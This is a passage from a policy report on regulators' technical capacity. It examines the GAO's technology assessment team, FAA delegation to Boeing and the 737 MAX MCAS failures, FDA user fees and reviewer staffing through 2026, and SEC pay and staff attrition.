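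In other ways GAO has improved on OTA. Its team publishes two-page explainers and gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024, which partly answers the old complaint about slowness. Its assessments now set out policy options, as OTA's did. The team is probably also harder to abolish because it belongs to a large audit agency, and opponents can't close it by deleting one line from a bill. However, it has to compete with auditors for money and suffers when GAO's whole budget is tight.

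The numbers don't measure how much knowledge was lost in the 24 years before GAO set up its team. By 2019 many of OTA's specialists must have retired or spent decades in other careers. We also can't tell how much worse Congress's decisions were without them, because nobody knows what OTA would have written or whether legislators would have followed its advice.

Congress also became less able to use such advice. In a review requested by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration (2019) found that committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and creating a small office to help committees recruit science advisers. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had spent almost two decades building up GAO instead. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, said that reviving OTA would not be a terrible idea, but he doubted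 that Congress would sustain an office it had declined to fund for 25 years.

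## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX: handing work to the manufacturer

Congress closed OTA by cutting off its money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was in a much stronger position, because no manufacturer can sell a new airliner in the United States without its approval. But over several decades it handed much of the work of checking new aircraft to the companies that build them. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators then examined the FAA's staffing, its dealings with Boeing and many internal documents. Because they were studying a disaster, their findings can't show how often delegation works well.

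### How delegation works

A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA for each new design, or an amended certificate for a new version of an old one. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with the safety rules, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA appoint qualified outsiders, called designees, to make some of these findings. Boeing's designees are Boeing employees, and the work goes roughly as follows:

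1. Boeing submits plans explaining how it will show compliance with each rule.
2. The FAA decides which items to keep and which to delegate. It should keep anything new or critical to safety.
3. Boeing's engineers carry out the analyses and tests.
4. FAA engineers check the items the agency has kept, and Boeing's designees check the rest on its behalf.
5. The FAA reviews some of the designees' work and issues the certificate.

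The FAA can delegate more as a project goes on. It gave Boeing 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks in 2013 (32%) and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. High shares were normal in the industry. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. But such percentages can mislead, because one safety assessment may matter more than dozens of routine checks.

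### From individual designees to company units

The FAA has delegated some of its certification work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers as designees. Some were company employees and others were independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization, which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorises a company, which runs a unit of designees. When Boeing developed the MAX, it chose and managed its own designees with little FAA involvement.

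According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a Boeing designee with a problem had to try to solve it inside the unit first. Designees could contact the FAA directly only to understand one of its documented methods, and then had to summarise the conversation for the unit. These rules spared the FAA's experts many individual enquiries but also reduced their contact with the people doing the checks.

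A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to know "we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check had disappeared. The older system gave designees a reason to care about the FAA's opinion as well as their employer's, though it was hardly strict. The FAA once took more than three years to remove a designee whose work worried it. Plans for licensed private auditors of AI models raise the same question of whose opinion the auditors will care about.

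Congress encouraged delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on certification problems, and the agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme. The FAA then expanded delegation on the committee's advice. Until the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, the agency still needed a reason to delegate work. The Act directed it to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety or the public interest required a limit.

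The 2018 law took effect on 5 October, 24 days before the first MAX crash. It can't have affected the aircraft's certification, which the FAA had completed in March 2017.

### What the flight-control software did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

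Boeing originally designed the MCAS software for steep turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, when the wings lose lift. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds. The redesigned software could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from 0.6.

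Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". In the final design, ten seconds was long enough for a full activation of 2.5 degrees (2.5 ÷ 0.27 = 9.3), and MCAS could then activate again.

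The FAA was partly responsible for the error, because the four-second assumption came from its own guidance, written for test pilots who know which fault to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the assumption.

### What Boeing told the FAA

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that calling it new would lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to the plan. Boeing's lawyer later told the House committee that the employees had decided at the meeting to keep the name MCAS, but the record shows that they kept it for internal use.

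The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated them to Boeing. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version of MCAS, and it spread its description of the software across several documents. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), which covers a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, also reports that Boeing failed to submit documents on the changes.

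| Information | Who knew at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS had gained much more power at low speed | Senior managers approved it in March 2016 | Some flight-test staff knew, but certification engineers and the pilot-training group did not |
| A test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond | At least four designees | No evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| MCAS might depend on a single faulty sensor | A designee asked about this in 2015 | The designee's concern did not reach the FAA |
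| Repeated activation could make the aircraft hard to control | A designee raised this in 2016 | The designee's concern did not reach the FAA |

The first row shows that some of the information was lost inside the FAA. Courthouse News also reported that government staff involved in flight testing knew of the changes, but the engineers responsible for certification did not.

Hours after Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign, the company asked the FAA's training group for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The group agreed, unaware that the software had changed. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated its approval of the redesign with its request to the FAA.

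The committee acknowledged that some of the designees' omissions were consistent with FAA regulations, which did not require designees to report every concern. A designee could therefore follow the rules and still leave the FAA unaware of a serious danger.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had had the same problem on its previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit showed that crew how to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log.

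On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*.

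### Staff and experience at the FAA's Boeing office

The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities. It found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. The inspector general counted 42 staff in the office. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people.

By these figures, each FAA engineer had about 63 designees to oversee. If an engineer spent half of a 220-day working year on oversight, she would have less than two days a year for each designee. She would spend the rest of her time on the office's other job, certifying the items the FAA had kept.

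The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some were new engineers with little certification experience. The review team did not establish how many of the 18 less senior engineers were new, but it warned that training new engineers could take up still more of the senior engineers' time.

The FAA also had very few certification staff who specialised in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. This was the expertise it most needed to assess MCAS, because the software was safe only if pilots reacted as Boeing expected.

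The inspector general had already found in 2015 that the FAA had no adequate way to work out how many people it needed to oversee company units, and that its inspections often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious risks. In February 2017 three unions warned that the Boeing office concentrated on certifying aircraft and put few resources into oversight. They also said that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60%. Unions have an interest in more jobs, but later investigations largely supported their claims.

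### Pressure on designees and FAA staff

In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the designees who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the House committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider such pressure a significant problem.

In a survey of the FAA's safety organisation in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in aircraft certification thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the organisation's 7,147 staff responded, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to do so. But the committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, including over the MAX's rudder cables and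 the 787's lightning protection. More experts would not have helped in those cases, because managers rejected the expert advice they already had.

### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation can point to an excellent safety record. Between 2010 and 2018, when company units were already in operation, American airlines had one passenger death, on roughly 10 million flights a year. This is strong evidence that delegation doesn't generally make flying dangerous, but weaker evidence about how well the FAA checked new designs, because many of the aircraft in service were older and the record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The 787, which Boeing also developed under the new system, was grounded for three and a half months in 2013 after battery fires.

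Manufacturers also know some things about their products better than any outside regulator can. Aviation authorities around the world delegate work to them for this reason, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved.

Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that ending delegation altogether would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Keeping just the MCAS safety documents in-house would have required a few more experienced people in an office of 45.

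The two Republicans who led their party on aviation in the House said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement* that the FAA had followed its certification process but had relied on assumptions it now had to re-examine. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also reports that both the FAA and Boeing followed the process. The House committee's Democratic staff accused the FAA of "regulatory capture", or serving the industry instead of the public. They argued that if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules needed changing.

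### Lost expertise or withheld information

People often cite the MAX as a case of a regulator losing its expertise. There is good evidence that the FAA had too few human-factors specialists in 2019, but staffing figures from a single year can't show a decline, and the agency may never have had enough specialists.

The evidence that Boeing withheld information is stronger. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud. Even if the FAA had reviewed the MCAS safety documents itself, its engineers would have read an outdated description of the software.

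More capacity would still have improved the FAA's chances. Experienced engineers with enough time could have asked how MCAS had changed during flight testing, and some of their colleagues knew the answer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of people who certify aircraft for a living, believed that with full knowledge of MCAS, the FAA would probably have demanded further analysis and discovered that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. The team also thought direct FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

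Delegation contributed to both problems. It gave the FAA's engineers less practice with the details, and important concerns reached the agency only if Boeing's employees chose to pass them on.

After the Lion Air crash the FAA learned what MCAS could do, and on 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Even with this information, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, so Boeing's silence could no longer fully explain the agency's decisions.

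### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions respond directly to the MCAS failures:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs.
- The FAA must approve the individual designees whom a company selects.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
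- Company supervisors face penalties if they interfere with designees' work.

Designees still work for the manufacturer. The act gives the FAA more control over them and more information, but the agency needs skilled staff to use either. Two months after the act passed, the inspector general reported that FAA engineers were still struggling to balance certification with oversight, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make designees independent enough. The official record lists two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations as open. One is for the FAA to change how it assesses new technology in old designs, which was the problem with MCAS.

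The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing also improperly influenced FAA simulator tests during the effort to return the MAX to service. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They were supposed to correct the assumption about reaction times that had proved wrong in both crashes.

In one example from the same committee's whistleblower report, an employee named Kucera had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass the tests. Even a conscientious person would find it hard to do both jobs well.

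The 2020 act also required experts to review delegation. After more than 250 interviews, the FAA expert panel described a gap in safety culture between Boeing's senior managers and other staff. Some designees doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The agency accepted them all in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

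### The door plug and the return of delegated work

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had failed to refit the bolts that held the panel in place. This was a production fault, whereas MCAS was a design problem, so reforms to design approval could not have prevented the accident.

In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* that the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production was not effective. The agency exceeded its minimum number of audits between 2021 and 2023, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), but the inspector general doubted that these audits could confirm whether Boeing was following the rules. The number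 of audits, like headcount, is therefore a poor measure of technical capacity.

Production pressure persisted at Boeing. In a May 2024 survey of its employees, only 47% answered favourably when asked whether their team kept up its standards despite schedule pressure, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

By then the FAA had taken back some work. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. After the door-plug failure, the agency limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factories.

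The FAA has since returned part of this work to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, it let the company issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely. That is a reasonable use of scarce staff, since an inspector on the factory floor can see missing bolts before other parts hide them. In October 2025, the agency raised the MAX production limit to 42 aircraft a month.

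Recent workforce figures are too broad to show whether the FAA has rebuilt its expertise. In February 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the agency had dismissed fewer than 400 of its 45,000 employees, all of them probationary and none of them "critical safety personnel". The FAA's Boeing office had only six senior engineers in 2019, and losing all six would not visibly change the agency's total headcount.

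## The Food and Drug Administration: paying for reviewers with industry fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help the agency employ its own doctors, chemists and statisticians. The companies still run the clinical trials and write the applications, but the agency's staff judge the results. The FAA, by contrast, coped with a heavy workload by letting Boeing's employees do much of the checking.

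FDA officials had long resisted charging companies for reviews. Woodcock and Junod's history of the fees describes a 1983 study that repeated doubts the agency had raised for at least three decades about whether such charges were wise or workable. By 1992, the FDA's reviews averaged more than 29 months, and 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

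### The bargain of 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act offered something to patients and companies alike. More reviewers would mean earlier access to new drugs and earlier earnings from them, as Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017) explains. The arrangement works as a cycle:

1. Companies pay a fee with most applications and annual fees for drugs they already sell.
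2. The FDA spends the money on reviewing drugs, mostly on staff.
3. In return it promises to meet deadlines. For 2002, for example, it agreed to review 90% of standard applications within ten months.
4. The law expires after five years, so the FDA and industry negotiate new goals and fees, and Congress votes on them.

A full application fee was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025. The FDA pools the fees instead of using each one to fund a particular review, and it aims to raise 80% of the money from annual product fees, which keeps its income steady. In 2024, application fees fell 25% short of the estimate, but total collections were only 0.1% short, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Under an earlier fee structure, a fall in applications cost the agency about $57 million over five years.

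| | Around the start | 2000–2001 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-years spent on drug review | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) | 5,153 (2025) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) | 12 months |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) | 8 months |
| Fees' share of the programme's spending | 7% (1993) | Almost 50% (2001) | 77% (2025) |

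The first two columns come from GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). The latest approval times come from the Chamber of Commerce, and the other 2025 figures come from the FDA. Priority drugs are those the agency expects to be a significant advance on existing treatments. Their approval time has risen since 2001, probably because in 2012 the FDA began counting its deadlines for most new types of drug from 60 days after submission. The staff figures are not perfectly comparable either, because Congress has let fees pay for more kinds of work, including safety monitoring after approval.

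It is less clear that the fees themselves made reviews faster. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003) reported on a Health Affairs study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Michigan, who found no effect from the fee programme. The headline could mislead, because the study credited the growth in staff, whatever the source of their pay. On this reading, Congress could have had the same improvement by paying for the reviewers itself, but it had not done so before 1992. The researchers also found no sign that the fees led the agency to favour larger companies.

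### The funding floor

If industry pays for reviewers, legislators may be tempted to spend public money on something else. The law therefore sets a floor under public funding. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Medical Product User Fee Reauthorization* (2017) calls such conditions "triggers" and notes that all four of the FDA's main fee programmes for medical products have them. The drug programme had to meet three in 2025:

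- The FDA's whole appropriation had to be at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. It was $3.52 billion, against a minimum of $1.59 billion.
- Congress had to specify the amount of fees in that year's appropriation act.
- The FDA had to spend at least as much public money on drug reviews as in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. It spent $399 million, against a minimum of $288 million.

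If the FDA misses these conditions, it cannot collect or spend the fees. GAO reported that the FDA would then have to dismiss reviewers it could not pay. In 2002 Congress relaxed the rule to allow a shortfall of up to 5% in drug-review spending, but the penalty is still severe enough to deter large cuts. If the FDA had spent $130 million less public money on drug reviews in 2025, it would have put another $1.36 billion of fee-funded work at risk.

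The second condition also means that, even with fees, the FDA's drug programme depends on Congress's annual appropriations, as the Office of Technology Assessment did. Unlike closing that office, however, defunding the drug programme would mean losing industry's money as well as saving the public's.

The floor on public funding has protected a smaller share of the programme over time, because it rises with inflation while the programme's total spending has grown more than sevenfold since 1997. In 2025 the floor for drug reviews was 16% of what the programme spent, and public funding could have fallen by 28% before reaching it.

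The spending floor also cost the rest of the FDA money. Officials could not tell how much they had spent on drug reviews until the end of the year, so they spent extra to be sure of meeting the minimum. They exceeded it by 23% in 1996 and 18% in 1997. Congress then used the 1997 amount as the base for future years, which made that year's extra spending a permanent requirement.

Between 1992 and 2000, the FDA's drug review staff grew by 84%, while the rest of its staff shrank by 15%, from 7,736 to 6,571. Total staffing hardly changed. GAO attributed the decline outside drug review to the minimum the FDA had to spend on drug reviews and to about $250 million in mandatory pay rises that Congress did not fund. The FDA could not take that money from drug reviews without risking its fees, so it cut staff elsewhere and inspected fewer medical device manufacturers. An oversight body that charges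 fees for one task can similarly lose technical capacity in its other tasks.

### What the deadlines measured

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* that the law set times for reviews, not for final approvals, so the FDA can meet a deadline by approving a drug, rejecting it or asking the company for more work. Of the standard applications it eventually approved, the FDA approved 54% in the first round of review in 1998, but only 37% in 2001. The agency and the industry both acknowledged that applications were going through more rounds so that the FDA could meet its goals. Over the same period, the median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients rose from about 13 months to 20.

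A more serious worry is that deadlines push reviewers into approving unsafe drugs. The evidence from early withdrawals is weak. Of 193 new drugs approved in the eight years before the act took effect, six were later withdrawn for safety reasons (3.1%). Of 259 approved in the next eight years, nine were withdrawn (3.5%), about one more than expected at the earlier rate. The increase looks larger when the same years are split into shorter periods, with withdrawals rising from 1.6% of drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.3% of those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that the numbers were too small to support this comparison. GAO agreed that the small numbers affected the rates but stood by its analysis.

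Withdrawals are also a crude measure of bad decisions. The antihistamine Seldane was dangerous mainly when patients took it with drugs its label warned against. Rezulin, which caused fatal liver failure in some patients, stayed on sale until safer alternatives arrived.

Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found a better comparison in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. They first showed that approvals had bunched up in the weeks before deadlines. Then they compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

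| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs had such problems. Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the safety differences were not statistically significant after correction. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline.

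Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so some of the difference could come from the drugs instead of the deadline. But a 1998 survey of the FDA's medical reviewers gives some support to the idea of pressure. The campaign group Public Citizen, which ran the survey, learned that reviewers had opposed 27 drugs approved in the previous three years, according to Lurie (2002), in a response to GAO's report on the fees. Reviewers disagree with their superiors for many reasons, and the survey can't show how often they did so before 1992.

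Even if deadlines did cause some bad approvals, patients also gained from getting good drugs earlier. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The lowest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times the highest estimate of the harm, which is a good argument for faster reviews. However, the harm estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on the market with serious side effects, and the benefit estimate depends on how much of the speedup the act caused.

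Hiring reviewers seems to have done more good than harm, and fixed deadlines probably made some decisions worse. The 1992 bargain included both because companies wanted deadlines in return for their fees, but a legislature could adopt either without the other.

### Hiring and keeping reviewers

The fees paid for more reviewers without making them much easier to keep. From 1998 to 2000 the FDA lost specialists faster than the government as a whole in five of the six main review professions. The gap was widest for statisticians:

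| Profession | FDA attrition rate | Government-wide |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical statisticians | 14.1% | 7.3% |
| Medical officers | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Pharmacologists | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Biologists | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Microbiologists | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Chemists | 5.8% | 6.1% |

If everyone is equally likely to leave, attrition of 14.1% leaves 63% of a team with at least three years' experience, compared with 80% at the government-wide rate for statisticians. FDA officials blamed higher salaries in industry, where companies value people who know how the agency reviews drugs. They responded by paying about 250 reviewers a retention allowance of up to 10% of basic pay.

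The deadlines may have contributed to departures. The 1997 renewal added deadlines for meetings with companies that were still developing drugs, and one comprehensive meeting could take 125 to 545 hours of staff time, the upper figure being about a third of a reviewer's working year. Reviewers skipped training to keep up. The FDA recommended about 20 days of training and professional development a year, but reviewers in its biologics centre, which handles products such as vaccines and gene therapies, completed only 12.

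In a survey that GAO cites, the share of companies that thought reviewers' lack of expertise was delaying approvals rose from 17% in 1995 to 27% in the latest round. When a staff grows fast and has little time to learn, its technical capacity per person can fall even as its total capacity rises.

In *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers* (2016), Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the careers of 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 (58%) went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The study covers one speciality and can't show whether the prospect of such jobs changed any decision. Research on the revolving door addresses that question more directly. The study also suggests that many reviewers stayed, because 26 departures from a group of 55 over about a decade is not a high rate.

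Congress tried to make recruitment easier in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act lets the FDA appoint outstanding scientific and technical candidates without the usual competition and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. That is far more than the old 10% allowance permitted, but still less than the most generous offers from industry.

The fees include money for the same purpose, but in 2025 the adjustment for "strategic hiring and retention" was only $4 million, or 0.3% of the fee target. That year the FDA's drug centre filled only one of four new reviewer posts created to handle a growing workload. Four posts are too few to judge a recruitment system by, but the agency had the money to fill them.

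### The layoffs of 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off about 3,500 FDA staff. The health department had promised to spare drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on other staff to run their meetings, computers and recruitment. AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs is in extreme jeopardy* (2025) reports that the dismissed staff included people who negotiate the industry fees. AgencyIQ warned that such deep cuts might push public spending on the agency below the minimum required for it to collect those fees.

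The FDA instead spent well above the minimum and collected $1.46 billion in fees. Staff-years in the drug programme rose by 3%, from 5,001 to 5,153. But this figure is a poor measure of how many experts were left by the end of the year, because the fiscal year had begun six months before the layoffs and the FDA counts paid leave as time worked. Most of the net increase came from headquarters, where staff-years rose from 288 to 411. The drug centre lost 41 staff-years, and the inspections office lost 30, or 18% of its total.

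Fee-funded payroll also rose, by $54 million, and industry negotiators asked why. *PDUFA VIII: Industry questions increased spending despite staff cuts* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the reasons included severance, payments for unused leave and hiring from before the layoffs. Companies learned that some of the fees they had paid for reviewers went to people leaving the agency. The FDA told them that benefits for former staff had always been an allowable cost.

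Meanwhile the programme's unspent fees grew by $117 million, to $414 million. About $79 million of this was legally unavailable, but the rest was enough for 11.5 weeks of operations. Such a reserve helps if Congress fails to pass a budget on time, but it can't replace experienced reviewers. The FDA's failure to rebuild its staff was not due to a lack of money.

More than a year later, the agency still had over 1,000 open jobs. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) described a "mass staff exodus" in 2025 that included early retirements as well as layoffs. By November 2026 the FDA was rebuilding its drug and biologics staff, but companies reported that dealing with the agency had become more difficult. In October some employees feared that a new performance assessment would lead to further layoffs, according to *This Week at FDA*, a bulletin from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals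 Society. That fear could make it harder for the agency to keep its remaining staff and attract applicants.

The FDA's leadership was also unsettled. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in 2026, and in August President Trump nominated Heidi Overton to succeed him. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts expected the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

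The effect on reviews is harder to establish. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still put median approval times at 12 and 8 months, which suggests that routine reviews had not collapsed. But a median can stay the same while the slowest reviews get much slower, and it doesn't measure the quality of decisions. Many of the drugs approved in 2026 had received FDA advice during development, before the experienced staff left, so a loss of expertise at that stage might not show up in approval figures for several years.

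The layoffs exposed a gap in the 1992 design. Its drafters worried that Congress would withdraw public money, so they penalized that. They did not provide for an administration that had the money but dismissed the staff. Because the floor is set in dollars, the FDA can meet it while losing experienced people.

### Negotiating the 2027 renewal

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires on 30 September 2027. Negotiations over the next five-year agreement began in autumn 2025 and ended in May 2026. In August the FDA published the proposed agreement, which keeps the existing review goals. Congress must now pass a new law to renew the authority.

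The FDA wanted to loosen the conditions that set a floor on public funding, but industry argued that this could make the agency depend even more on fees, according to Gingery (2026), in *PDUFA VIII: Industry Says Spending Trigger Changes Could Make US FDA More Fee-Dependent*. Companies have a financial reason to argue this, because they would probably have to make up any lost public money. But the public shares their interest here, since a regulator with two sources of income is less dependent on either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) lists several planned changes to the fees but none to the floor.

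The companies that FDA reviewers oversee also pressed the agency to restaff, and became some of the strongest defenders of the reviewers' jobs. Under the proposal, the agency would set aside enough money to bring the drug programme back to its 2025 staffing level, with adjustments for people it had dismissed. It could spend this money only on hiring and retaining drug-review staff. According to the FDA's minutes, companies supported the plan on condition that they would get unused money back through lower fees.

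That support has limits because companies want fast, predictable reviews but have less reason to pay for work that might take a profitable drug off the market. The first two versions of the act did not let the FDA spend fees on broader safety monitoring after approval. Congress allowed it in 2002, with industry's agreement. Public Citizen has complained that consumer groups cannot join the main negotiations, where the FDA and industry settle which work the fees will support. The agency holds separate meetings for patient and consumer groups, but these groups have no power to withhold agreement.

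The administration next sends the deal to Congress, usually in January of the final year. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior official did not expect this to affect renewal. The deadline gives legislators a strong reason to act, because without a new law the drug programme would lose its main source of income.

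The proposed reserve would stop the FDA from spending money meant for reviewers' salaries on other things. The health department could still block hires or dismiss staff again. Preventing that would require protections in employment law or a minimum number of qualified staff written into the act, and the published agreement contains neither.

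## The Securities and Exchange Commission: higher pay and the revolving door

Industry fees let the FDA hire more reviewers but did little to close the gap between their pay and what drug companies offered. Congress addressed pay more directly at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets in shares, bonds and investment funds. In 2002 it let the agency pay above the normal civil service scale. Attrition figures exist from before and after the change, and economists have studied where financial regulators go when they leave.

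### Why staff left in the late 1990s

More than 1,000 people, about a third of the SEC's staff, left between 1998 and 2000, according to GAO's *Human Capital Challenges Require Management Attention* (2001). About half of them were lawyers. The SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*, a plan the agency sent to Congress in March 2002, gives an attrition rate for 2000 of 13.8% across the agency, about twice the government-wide rate of 6.8%, and 17.5% among its lawyers.

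GAO surveyed the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners (who inspect brokers and fund managers). Of the former staff who replied, 78% said pay was an important reason for leaving, and 57% said their chances of promotion were. SEC officials told GAO that their staff often earned half as much as people in comparable private jobs, and 18% to 39% less than staff at other federal financial regulators. The officials had a reason to stress pay because they wanted more money from Congress, but the survey supports their emphasis on it.

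The departures hurt the SEC because recruits took a long time to learn the work. The SEC estimated that they were at most 50% productive after one year and 80% after two. By 1999, the examiners who left had stayed an average of 1.9 years, down from 2.9 in 1992, so they typically left before becoming fully productive. In the New York office, 65% of the lawyers had less than three years' service. GAO's *Increased Workload Creates Challenges* (2002) describes the SEC as largely reacting to problems instead of looking for them.

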